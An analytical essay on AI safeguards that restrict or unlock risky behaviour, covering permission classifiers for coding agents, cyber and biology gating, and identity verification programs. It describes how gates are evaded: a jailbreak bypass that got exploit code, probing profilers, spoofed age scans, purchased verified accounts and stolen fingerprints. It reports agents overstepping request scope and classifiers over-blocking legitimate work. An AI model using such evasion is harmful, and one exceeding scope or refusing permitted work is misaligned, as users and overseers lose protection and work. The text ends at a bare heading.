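In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human reviewers. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. They blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

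| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. Adding similarly inattentive reviewers after the classifier would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers' block rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

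The gap is too large to be chance, but the test environment probably exaggerates it, because the testers had a reason to finish and no code of their own to lose. Anthropic designed the study and sells the product, and it doesn't report how many different commands the study used. If a few commands appeared hundreds of times, the classifier's 89% is based on far fewer independent cases than 1,053.

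The study also used clearly dangerous commands, whereas the classifier's main weakness is in judging whether a user has consented to a danger it has already recognized. The study measured only how many dangerous commands each side caught, so a reviewer who blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Anthropic's evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those working on the most sensitive systems may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of an ordinary session in either mode.

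### Habitual clickers, careful reviewers and no check at all

Whether auto mode makes someone safer depends on what they would do without it. Out of 50 dangerous actions, all 50 would run with no check, about 43 would get past reviewers like the paid testers, and 8 or 9 would get past the classifier at its March miss rate of 17%. A careful reviewer who caught 95% would let 2 or 3 through. These numbers are only a rough guide because they come from different tests, but a reviewer would have to catch more than about 83% of dangerous actions to do better than the classifier.

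Few users are likely to stay that careful. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and that users approved 97% of the prompts they did get. The 97% alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of actions if only 50 in 10,000 were dangerous. The decline over long sessions in the tester study is better evidence. The users who approved 97% of prompts also rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests people do review when a question is worth their attention.

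In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement for people who skip permission checks and arguably a step backward for those who review every action carefully, and said it was meant mainly for the first group. Since August, the company has been making auto mode the default on one plan after another. A default also applies to careful reviewers who never chose it, so being better than no check is no longer enough to justify it. It is fairer to compare a default with users who approve actions out of habit, provided that most users behave like the testers. For risky changes to live systems, the careful reviewer is still the right comparison, and Anthropic still advises people to review those changes themselves.

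Auto mode also lets the agent do more, because a user who no longer has to approve each step can leave it running for hours. More actions mean more chances for a false unlock. At the rates above, someone who previously approved actions out of habit could run about five times as many before the same number of dangerous ones got through, but someone who previously reviewed them carefully would have no such margin.

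### An 81% miss rate on ambiguous requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as deleting old files, canceling computing jobs and restarting services. Some requests named a single target, while others only hinted that some old items needed attention. Targets the agent was allowed to change sat beside similar ones it had to leave alone. A language model judged the agent's 253 attempted changes against an answer key that listed the permitted targets for each request.

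Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond the key, a miss rate of 81% (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%). This differs from Anthropic's 17% partly because the two tests counted different things. The agent made 93 of the 253 changes by editing files inside the project, which the allow rules let through without review. Of the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones.

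The remaining gap comes largely from the choice of cases. Anthropic's 52 actions came from ordinary work in which the agent had accidentally overstepped, while Ji and colleagues deliberately wrote requests with unclear limits. They say the two rates aren't directly comparable.

The answer key is also open to question. Ji and colleagues say it mechanically applies the limits in each request. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave the same 128 requests to the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. They found that 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the results of earlier commands. In one case, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose, but the key permitted deleting only the user's own.

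Even a careful human reviewer couldn't have found those rules in the conversation. The 81% therefore mostly measures how often auto mode lets the agent guess when a request is unclear, rather than how often it misses an obvious danger. But a wrong guess can still delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer could have stopped to ask whose files the user meant.

### Judging danger and judging permission

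Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which targets the agent could change, and reran each product's classifier on the same recorded actions.

| | Out-of-scope actions missed, before | After | Authorized actions blocked, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

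Stating the permission reduced both kinds of error, whereas moving a threshold would have reduced one and increased the other. The rates are uncertain, particularly for Claude Code, whose classifier missed 10, 13 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, which real users' instructions often won't be. Still, when the agents repeated the whole tasks with these sentences, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs.

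Using a stronger model did not make up for the lack of this information. It didn't reduce misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to do any of the second-stage reviews and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. On another set of 224 authorized actions, the same change raised false restrictions from 23 to 134.

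Codex rates danger and permission separately, which reveals another kind of error. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 76 out-of-scope actions low on authorization. It blocked all 46 that it also rated high risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium risk, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible. In Anthropic's misses, by contrast, the classifier recognized the danger but excused it because the action seemed permitted. Combining the two judgments into one score allows both mistakes, unless a lack of permission is enough to block an action by itself.

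In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the action fixed and varied only whether it was permitted. For example, a refund is allowed while an employee has authority to issue it and forbidden once that authority is withdrawn. The main test had 160 cases, half allowed and half forbidden, so a reviewer that judged only how dangerous the action was could do no better than chance.

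Two of the eight guardrails, or reviewing systems, got all 160 cases right. Qwen3Guard, which classifies content as safe or unsafe, allowed every lawful action but also 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Auto mode wasn't among the eight. The cases included evidence of permission that real requests often lack, so the perfect scores show that a model can judge permission when it has the facts. This fits the improvement Yang and colleagues got by stating the limits.

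A reviewer can also have a high blocking rate without judging whether actions are permitted. One setup let none of the 80 forbidden actions run, but it correctly denied only 22 of them. The other 58 didn't run because the software couldn't read the format of the model's answer. The same setup completed only 10 of the 80 lawful actions.

Jing and colleagues tested a safeguard in which a second reviewer can veto the first, using 1,215 requests governed by formal access policies. The best single reviewer wrongly approved 1 of the 448 forbidden requests. The second reviewer caught that error but also rejected 171 lawful requests that the first had approved. On that mix of requests, the extra review was worthwhile only if one false unlock was more than 171 times as bad as one false restriction.

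## Requiring separate proof before unlocking cyber and biology help

A second reviewer that reads the same request as the first still can't tell who sent it. In cybersecurity and biology, who sent the request is often what matters most, so Anthropic and OpenAI have largely separated the two jobs of dual gating. A classifier restricts risky requests from everyone, and evidence about the person or organization, such as a passport or business registration, unlocks more help.

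Anthropic does this with the two models described earlier. Anyone can use Claude Fable, while vetted users can apply for Claude Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards in their field.

### The same request from different people

In July 2026, Anthropic published the four groups into which Fable 5's classifiers sort cybersecurity requests.

| Group | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
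|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorized break-in attempts), writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analyzing logs | Allow |

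"Dual use" means the same help is useful to both attackers and defenders. Penetration testers imitate attackers, so their requests look like an attacker's. Anthropic said the two differ in who is doing the work and under what authorization. It expected to block the high-risk group until it could limit access to "known good actors".

No classifier can tell two identical requests apart. Suppose 1 in 200 people who ask for a working exploit is an attacker, and all the requests look alike. An accurate classifier then gives each person a risk score of 0.5%. If helping an attacker is 10,000 times as bad as refusing an honest tester, the unlock threshold is about 0.01%, and the product should refuse all 200. Only further evidence about the people can bring some below the threshold.

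Anthropic ran into a similar problem three days after it launched Fable 5. On June 12, the US government imposed export controls that required the company to cut off foreign nationals, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1, after the government lifted the controls.

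### A broad block that allowed an early release

The classifier still has a permissive role in this design, because blocking biology queries let Anthropic release the model sooner to programmers, lawyers and everyone else. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the general release by weeks or months.

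Most of the people who benefited from the early release were not the ones who bore its drawbacks. Programmers got a stronger model sooner, while virologists got a product that sent most of their work to an older model.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* gives the current fallback rules. Flagged cybersecurity requests fall back to Claude Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5. Requests that try to extract the model's reasoning get no fallback. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger a fallback. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and it may fall back again if the flagged message is still there.

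Safeguards of this kind can also affect ordinary work. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, while Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. When Fable's safeguards intervened on cybersecurity tasks, Opus 4.8 completed them instead, which probably explains at least part of the gap.

### The safety margin and how it moved

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin protects against jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past the safeguards.

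Suppose harmful requests normally score at least 60, and an attacker can reword a request to lower its score by 15. With a restriction threshold of 50, a harmful request that would have scored 60 scores 45 and gets through. With a threshold of 30, the same trick works only on requests that would have scored below 45, which are probably harmless. But the lower threshold also blocks every request from honest users that scores between 30 and 50.

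For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The changes since then have gone in both directions.

| 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| June | Fable 5 launches | More than 95% of sessions have no fallback |
| July | Stricter cyber classifier | Blocks one known bypass over 99% of the time, but flags more harmless coding and debugging |
| August | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
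| September | Fable 5.1, with new cyber rules | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per Claude Code session |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The launch figure is an average over all sessions, so it shows little about how often specialists' sessions fall back. Suppose security researchers and biologists account for 2% of sessions, and 90% of those sessions fall back. If 3% of all other sessions fall back too, the overall rate is still below 5%. SC Media reported soon after the launch that security researchers were complaining about blocks on harmless tasks.

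The July change followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same and concluded that the bypass had only gotten into the safety margin. The government imposed export controls after learning of the report, so officials may have taken it more seriously than Anthropic did. Anthropic worked with the government on the stricter classifier and gave no figure for the extra false restrictions when announcing the change.

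In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define harmless and dangerous biology, asked experts to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples, rather than only moving a threshold. People asking about lab results, symptoms or coursework benefited most. Better training can reduce false restrictions without increasing false unlocks. Anthropic confirmed that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but that doesn't tell us how often it would miss such research.

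The September improvement came partly from a policy change. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but it still isn't allowed to write exploits for them. A request that the old classifier blocked as intended could therefore go through under the new rules, even if the classifier were no more accurate. Anthropic also said it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model has greater cyber skills, yet got fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. Both can be true if the classifier is better at telling allowed requests from prohibited ones, or if Anthropic now wants to block fewer kinds of request.

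The November figures come from early tests reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, and Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before. If the reductions compound, biology fallbacks are now at about 9% of their launch level, and cyber blocks are at about 16% of their level before Fable 5.1. These estimates are rough because Anthropic measured the changes on different products and in different ways.

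The cyber classifier still seems to make more mistakes than the biology one. When Anthropic blocks a request before any answer begins, it bills users for biology requests but not cyber ones, and says it charges in the categories with the lowest false positive rates. Despite the August change, Fable still falls back when asked about much of virology, toxicology and drug design, so Anthropic recommends against using it for professional biology research.

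### What Anthropic asks applicants to prove

Specialists who need more can apply for verification. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it permits | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorized testing of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
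| Who can apply | Individuals and organizations | Organizations | Organizations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number. For Red Team Access, it must also attest that it runs background checks, controls its staff's devices and limits outgoing network traffic. It also needs evidence of its work, such as an industry accreditation for a testing firm. A small firm without one can show a year-old registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and a redacted report or client reference. The US government helps review applications for Specialized Access.

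Some of the criteria concern facts that no prompt would reveal. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the risks that someone could compel an organization to hand over its access and that the organization's customers could repurpose the model's capabilities. Anthropic is more cautious with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

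Approval doesn't remove every restriction. All tiers prohibit extortion, denial-of-service attacks, election interference and the mass destruction of data, much as some limits in Claude Code apply even if the user consents. Approved users may still find permitted work blocked. A security firm needs separate approval to use its access for clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet approve products that let clients prompt the model themselves.

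In biology, Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government. Approved professionals get Mythos with safeguards designed for research and development, while the other safeguards stay in place. OpenAI's narrower equivalent, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access.

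### Hardware keys and a faulty check at OpenAI

OpenAI's cyber program, which began in February 2026, similarly separated monitoring from access. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) described classifiers that monitor all users for suspicious activity, and a route based on identity and trust for people doing higher-risk work. By April, the company was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argued for clear, objective criteria, such as identity checks, because the company didn't think it appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

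The program is now part of OpenAI Daybreak, which has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register at least one hardware security key. The key is a small device holding a login secret that nobody can copy off it, so a thief who learns the user's password still can't get in. By contrast, a ChatGPT account that has passed an age check stays exempt from age prediction even if someone else starts using it. But owners can still lend out their hardware keys, and having a key doesn't show that the owner is honest.

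Individuals can lose Daybreak access and have to verify their identity again if they turn off the required security settings or no longer have a qualifying key registered.

Approved users still face restrictions. Blue reduces refusals on two of OpenAI's models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the more capable GPT-6 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red. OpenAI's systems can still block, slow or reroute a request, and the model can refuse it. Developers also have to select the Daybreak setting in their requests, so the safer treatment is the default even for approved users.

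OpenAI discovered a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected Blue accounts. It apologized and invited the users to apply again under the current rules, without guaranteeing approval. The company didn't explain what had gone wrong or say how many accounts lost access, so it's unclear whether the fault let in anyone dangerous.

The episode shows that verification also has an error rate. One advantage over a risk score was that OpenAI had a list of approved accounts, so it could withdraw permission from all the affected ones at once. But honest users lost access too, and any dishonest users kept whatever they had already obtained.

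### When two checks share a weakness

Suppose a risk score based on an account's history misses 12% of attackers, and a separate identity check misses 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.6% of attackers (12% of 5%) get past both. If every attacker who gets past the identity check also gets past the score, 5% get past both, and the score adds no protection beyond the identity check.

Two checks can use different evidence and still tend to miss the same attackers. Suppose one attacker in ten is a professional who beats the score 75% of the time and the identity check 32% of the time, perhaps by setting up a plausible company and writing the way its staff would. The other attackers beat the score 5% of the time and the identity check 2% of the time. The overall miss rates are still 12% and 5%, and within each group the two errors are independent. But about 2.5% of attackers get past both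 checks, and 96% of those are professionals. The identity check stops 98% of the amateurs who beat the score but only 68% of the professionals, who may be more dangerous.

In the exploit example, 1 in 200 people was an attacker and the unlock threshold was 0.01%. Suppose also that the identity check admits 90% of honest testers and the score clears 95% of them.

| What a person must pass | Attackers who pass | Risk among people who pass |
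|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 12% | 0.063% |
| Identity check alone | 5% | 0.028% |
| Both, with independent errors | 0.6% | 0.0035% |
| Both, with one attacker in ten a professional | 2.5% | 0.015% |
| Both, with errors that coincide | 5% | 0.029% |

Unlocking is justified only if the two checks' errors are independent, or nearly so. A company that tested the checks separately would measure miss rates of 12% and 5% in every row of the table, so it couldn't tell which row applied. To find out, it would have to ask the same testers to try to beat both checks.

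The table also assumes that a person has to pass both checks. If passing either one is enough, 16.4% of attackers get through when the errors are independent, which is worse than using the score alone. Fable and Mythos partly work this way, because an attacker can either try to slip a request past Fable's classifiers or try to get approved for Mythos. (Stealing or buying an approved account is another possibility.)

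Verification can still make the system safer, because it allows the public classifier to be stricter. If honest specialists can use Mythos instead, Anthropic can block nearly all exploit requests on Fable. If this lowered the classifier's miss rate from 12% to 4%, 8.8% of attackers would get through on one model or the other, even if all of them tried both. Mythos users also face some safeguards, so a false identity doesn't unlock everything.

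### What a second signal costs honest users

Separate proof requires more personal data. An independent researcher has to provide a government ID and possibly a selfie, and an employee on a red team may need a background check. Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain data, with exceptions for some organizations, so their work is still subject to monitoring by the company after they are verified.

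Requiring separate proof also excludes people. Independent researchers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, but not for Red Team Access, however good they are at writing exploits. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its life science program isn't open to biologists without an institution. A classifier that uses only the request treats a self-taught researcher the same as a large security firm. Once credentials unlock the best tools, false restrictions mostly affect people without an employer to confirm their credentials.

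The third drawback of requiring separate proof is added administrative work, since a company using a shared signal has only one policy to write, test and explain. OpenAI's long help page for Daybreak users whose access isn't working shows that users can be wrongly restricted for reasons unrelated to their risk, such as using the wrong project, leaving a setting off or sending requests through an unsupported channel.

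These objections have to be weighed against the possible harm, since a false unlock could help someone attack a hospital's network or develop a biological weapon. Two people can send the same words for opposite reasons, so improving the classifier's analysis of the text won't distinguish them. Separate proof also lets a company adjust the thresholds for restricting and unlocking independently. For example, Anthropic can make Fable less strict for biology students without changing which laboratories get Mythos.

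For these reasons, separate proof seems justified for exploits and dangerous biology, but not for every related request. Nobody should have to prove their identity to ask about a blood test. The August and September changes moved some requests out of the group that requires proof, one by improving the classifier and the other partly by changing the rules. As that group shrinks, fewer people have to identify themselves.

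A company can also limit the task instead of vetting the person. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos was available through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities. As Pogorelec reported, Claude Enterprise customers can use it even if they are outside the verification program. This approach doesn't depend on judging anyone's intentions correctly, but it only helps people whose work fits the product.

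### Granting access together with extra monitoring

Computer security researchers worked on a similar problem long before chatbots. In multilevel security, which governments use for classified information, each document has a sensitivity level and each person has a clearance. People may read only documents at or below their own level, no matter how urgently they need one just above it. Risk-adaptive access control instead estimates the risk of each request and weighs it against the need for access.

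Pau-Chen Cheng and colleagues at IBM developed one version in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (2007). Their model, Fuzzy MLS, calculates risk by multiplying the chance that a reader will leak a document by the damage the leak would do. The chance is higher the further the document's level exceeds the reader's clearance, and lower if the reader has a clear need to know. The system grants access if the risk is below a "soft" boundary and refuses if it is above a "hard" boundary. Between the two, it grants access but reduces the risk through measures such as closer auditing or deducting from a limited risk budget.

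Suppose leaking a document would do 1,000 units of damage, the soft boundary is 5 and the hard boundary is 50. A fully cleared analyst with a 0.1% chance of leaking it has a risk of 1 and can read it. An analyst one level down, with a 2% chance, has a risk of 20 and can read it under closer auditing. A contractor with a 10% chance has a risk of 100 and can't read it.

Fuzzy MLS is a form of dual gating, since it uses one number both to restrict access and to permit it. But that number reflects evidence from outside the request, because a clearance normally depends on a background investigation. The middle zone is also more permissive than a default mode, since people there get what they asked for and accept more scrutiny in return.

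Good monitoring can make up for checks that share a weakness. In the unlock formula, a check on the user lowers p, the probability that the user is risky, while monitoring lowers L, the harm if they are. If monitoring prevented 80% of the harm in the exploit example, helping an attacker would be 2,000 times as bad as refusing a tester, instead of 10,000 times, and the unlock threshold would rise from 0.01% to 0.05%. Requiring both checks would then be enough even if their errors coincided completely, and so would the identity check alone.

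Anthropic and OpenAI already combine permission with monitoring. Anthropic requires data retention in its cyber program to watch for misuse, and OpenAI warned in April that it might limit its more permissive models where it can't see how customers use them. Anthropic also has a list of uses that no tier permits, which works like a hard boundary.

Monitoring helps only if someone can act in time. A company can cut off an attacker who needs the model for a week-long intrusion, but it can't take back an exploit or a laboratory method that someone has already copied. The reduction in risk from monitoring is also hard to estimate. Fuzzy MLS has the same problem, since its probabilities come from a formula its designers chose, not from records of real leaks.

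Customers also have good reasons to resist monitoring, especially when their prompts contain confidential code. Anthropic's planned Enterprise Frontier Safeguards would store the data in the customer's own cloud and, by default, leave any human review to the customer. Anthropic says it could still detect and respond to misuse. This should work well against a single rogue employee, but much less well if the reviewer is misusing the model or the whole company is a front.

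## How people manipulate the permissive side

When a low risk score gives someone access to riskier model behavior than the default, people who don't qualify have a reason to look like those who do. A front company that passes a verification program is one example.

If a classifier can only restrict, the most anyone gains by fooling it is default mode. In the first example of 1,000 accounts, the 20 minors already in default mode would therefore have no reason to change how they behave. Once a low score unlocks adult material, those 20 gain by seeming older, and the 75 restricted minors have more to gain by avoiding restriction than before. The 160 adults in default mode also gain by seeming older, so some honest users will start changing their behavior to seem older too.

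### When faking pays

Research on "strategic classification" examines how people change their behavior to get the result they want from a classifier. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with the finding that children whose parents own many books do better at school. If a school used this to choose students, parents would soon find out and buy books without reading them.

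Their model is a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier. Contestant sees it and can then alter their own features, but must give up some utility to do so. Acceptance is worth 1 to Contestant and rejection −1, so faking is worthwhile whenever it takes less than 2 units of utility. By the same rule, a user of an AI product fakes when the unlock is worth more to them than what they give up to fake.

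In the threshold example, the 602 accounts with the lowest scores belonged to 600 adults and 2 minors. Unlocking them brought a net gain of 402, since each adult gained 1 and each minor lost 99. If the other 98 minors can fake their way into this group, at costs spread evenly from $0 to $49 (counting time and trouble as money), two more minors get in for every dollar the unlock is worth to them.

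| Value of the unlock to a minor | Minors who fake | Minors unlocked | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 2 | 402 |
| $1 | 2 | 4 | 204 |
| $2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| $5 | 10 | 12 | −588 |
| $20 | 40 | 42 | −3,558 |

The classifier is the same in every row. A company that tested it before launch, when nobody had a reason to fake, would count the 2 minors in the first row and conclude that unlocking was safe. At $5, the adults' benefit would have to be nearly twice as large for unlocking to break even.

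The 12% miss rate reported for ChatGPT's age prediction looks optimistic as a forecast for adult mode, because the figure dates from a time when fooling the system didn't give teenagers access to erotica. If OpenAI had launched the feature, more teenagers would probably have tried to fool the system.

A designer who expects faking can raise the cut-off. If a product requires a score of 60 as evidence that someone is an adult, and minors can easily fake up to 15 points, raising the cut-off to 75 keeps out every minor whose real score is below 60. But an adult with a real score of 65 must then fake 10 points or lose access. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to set such rules when the effort needed to make a change has a fairly simple mathematical form. They proved that without that restriction, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so probably no fast method always works.

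They also tested their approach on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where it did better than a standard classifier even when spammers faked only a little and the assumed costs of faking were partly wrong.

Hardt and colleagues don't think keeping the rules secret is a robust alternative. Details leak, and outsiders can often work out a classifier's rules by watching whom it accepts.

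### The Carnival Booth argument

Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002) applied this last point to airports in *Carnival Booth*, a paper for an MIT course. In 1999 the US Federal Aviation Administration had introduced the Computer Assisted Passenger Screening system (CAPS), which compared travelers with a secret profile and picked out those with the highest threat scores for closer inspection. Passengers didn't know the profile, but they could tell they had been picked when a guard unpacked their bags.

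Suppose an airport can thoroughly search 8 of every 100 passengers. If it picks all 8 at random, everyone has an 8% chance of being searched. If it picks 6 by profile and 2 at random, a group planning an attack can first have its members travel unarmed and note who gets searched. The group can then send someone the profile never flags, whose chance of being searched is about 2%.

Chakrabarti and Strauss arbitrarily assumed that a thorough search catches an armed attacker 75% of the time and ordinary screening 25% of the time. The table applies these rates to two attackers, one of whom has not tested the system and is assumed, for illustration, to have a 40% chance of being flagged by the profile.

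| Chance of catching the attacker | 8 at random | 6 by profile, 2 at random |
|---|---|---|
| Profile flags the attacker 40% of the time | 29% | 46% |
| Profile never flags the attacker | 29% | 26% |

Profiling is better whenever the profile has more than a 6% chance of flagging the attacker. With these numbers, it would catch more attackers overall unless more than 85% of them had tested the system first. That is much better than the paper's conclusion suggests, though the attackers who prepare most carefully may also be the most dangerous.

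The loss from profiling looks small, at 3 percentage points, because ordinary screening catches most of the attackers who are caught in both columns. If ordinary screening caught nobody, random searches would catch 6% of attackers, and the profile system would catch only 1.5% of those who had learned to avoid it. An unlocked account with no other safeguards is closer to the case where ordinary screening catches nobody.

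The argument holds only if the group's members have different scores, those scores stay fairly stable from one trip to the next, and members can tell whether the profile flagged them. Test trips must also be cheap and safe, which the paper justified by noting that police have no reason to arrest an unarmed passenger. The method works badly or not at all for a lone attacker with a high score, or against a profile that changes often.

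Chakrabarti and Strauss didn't know the real distribution of scores, so they simulated 7,000 attacks for each of several possibilities. After four trips without a flag, the chosen member was less likely to be caught than under random searches, and after six the profile was useless. Making the profile more accurate hardly changed this. But the simulation measured only how the final attack went, not how many people the group needed. With their less accurate profile, roughly seven in ten recruits would score low enough to avoid a flag, but with the more accurate one only about one in six would, so a small group might not have anyone suitable.

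AI products make this kind of testing easier than airlines did. An account usually costs less than a plane ticket, and its owner can see which version it has. A low score also brings a greater benefit under dual gating because it unlocks riskier model behavior, whereas under CAPS it only spared the passenger a search.

The paper mainly recommended improving the screening that everyone goes through. If ordinary screening caught 40% of attackers instead of 25%, the random system would catch about 43% overall. The equivalent for an AI product is to keep strong safeguards that don't depend on the score.

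### A game character with an adult's face

In April 2025, the chat platform Discord was testing face scans to control access to some spaces and settings. *Age Verification Using Facial Scans* (Schneier, 2025) quotes Discord as saying that the scan ran on the user's device and that neither Discord nor its vendor stored the information. Schneier, a security expert, looked forward to videos of people beating the scans with disguises.

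On July 25, a user posted screenshots of Discord's age check accepting a character from the video game *Death Stranding* as an adult, according to PinkNews' *Users claim Discord's age verification test can be tricked* (2025). The check required users to open and close their mouths, which was meant to show that the camera was pointing at a living person. The same trick worked on Reddit's check, according to The Express Tribune's *Players in UK are bypassing age verification using Death Stranding 2*. Reddit used Persona, which now checks ages for ChatGPT, but the episode doesn't show how well Persona's current check would work.

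These incidents show that the checks could fail, but not how often they did. Deleting the images protects users' privacy, but it also prevents a company from finding earlier fakes once it learns about a trick.

By February 2026, Discord was moving to teen restrictions by default. An "age inference" system would automatically exempt most adults. According to the digital-rights group EFF, the system relied on account age, device and activity data, and wider patterns of use. Only people it couldn't identify as adults would need a face scan or an ID. Users the system already accepts therefore have less reason to fake a face scan, but teenagers have a new reason to make their accounts look like an adult's.

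### Four dollars for a verified account

In January 2026, Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, began requiring age checks for chat worldwide to limit contact between adults and children under 16 (Roblox, 2026). A month later, 45% of its 144 million daily users had completed one, according to Roblox's *Moving Beyond Self-Reported Age* (2026).

The Next Web's *Roblox splits its user base into three age-gated tiers* reported that verified Roblox accounts were on sale within days. FlowingData (2026) quotes Wired's finding that eBay sellers were offering accounts verified for children as young as 9 for as little as $4. The Daily Dot found an account for ages 18 to 20 listed at $2.99 and two for ages 13 to 15 listed at $5 and $19.99. eBay was removing such listings, according to MediaPost's *Roblox Age-Verification Faces Widespread Criticism*.

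On Roblox, a user may have reason to pose as either older or younger. An adult can chat only with users aged 16 or over and with trusted friends, while a child aged 9 to 12 can chat with others under 16. An adult who wants to reach children would therefore want a child's account, and a child who wants to talk to adults would want an adult's. Because every age band unlocks something that another lacks, designers need to guard against false claims in both directions.

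A market can also make faking worthwhile for more people. In the earlier example, only 10 of the 98 minors would fake their way to a feature worth $5, because faking would cost the others more than that. If someone sold ready-made access for $4, all 98 could get in, regardless of their own skill or patience.

In August 2026, *Roblox vows to make changes* (Moon, 2026) reported that Australia's safety regulator had found that adults could still contact children on Roblox. That doesn't show that bought accounts were the cause. The listings show that buying an account is a cheap way around the check, but nobody has published how many people have done it.

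### Genesis Market and the look of a trusted customer

Websites that watch for fraud often treat a familiar computer as low risk and let its owner in with fewer checks. Genesis Market, a criminal marketplace, sold buyers a way to make their computers look familiar. It opened in March 2018 and offered data stolen from more than 1.5 million infected computers, including over 80 million login credentials, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Marketplace Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*.

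Genesis differed from other markets for stolen passwords because it also sold access to "browser fingerprints", an analyst told The Record. These combine a device's cookies, the small files websites use to recognize returning visitors, with details that identify the device. Cookies can let someone log in without a second proof of identity (Fortune, 2023). A thief who bought a victim's data could therefore look like the account's real owner and pass anti-fraud systems that would have stopped someone who had only the password.

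In April 2023, law enforcement agencies from 17 countries shut the market down. They seized 11 domain names, and on April 4 and 5 police in 13 countries arrested more than 100 suspects and searched 200 properties, according to Eurojust, the EU's agency for judicial cooperation.

The signs of a trusted customer were real but belonged to someone other than the fraudster, so the fraud detectors hadn't necessarily misread them. A more accurate classifier trained on the same signs would have had the same weakness. This kind of false unlock also harms honest customers, because the low fraud scores they had earned over years of ordinary use made their accounts more valuable to steal.

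### What changes when a user states a profession

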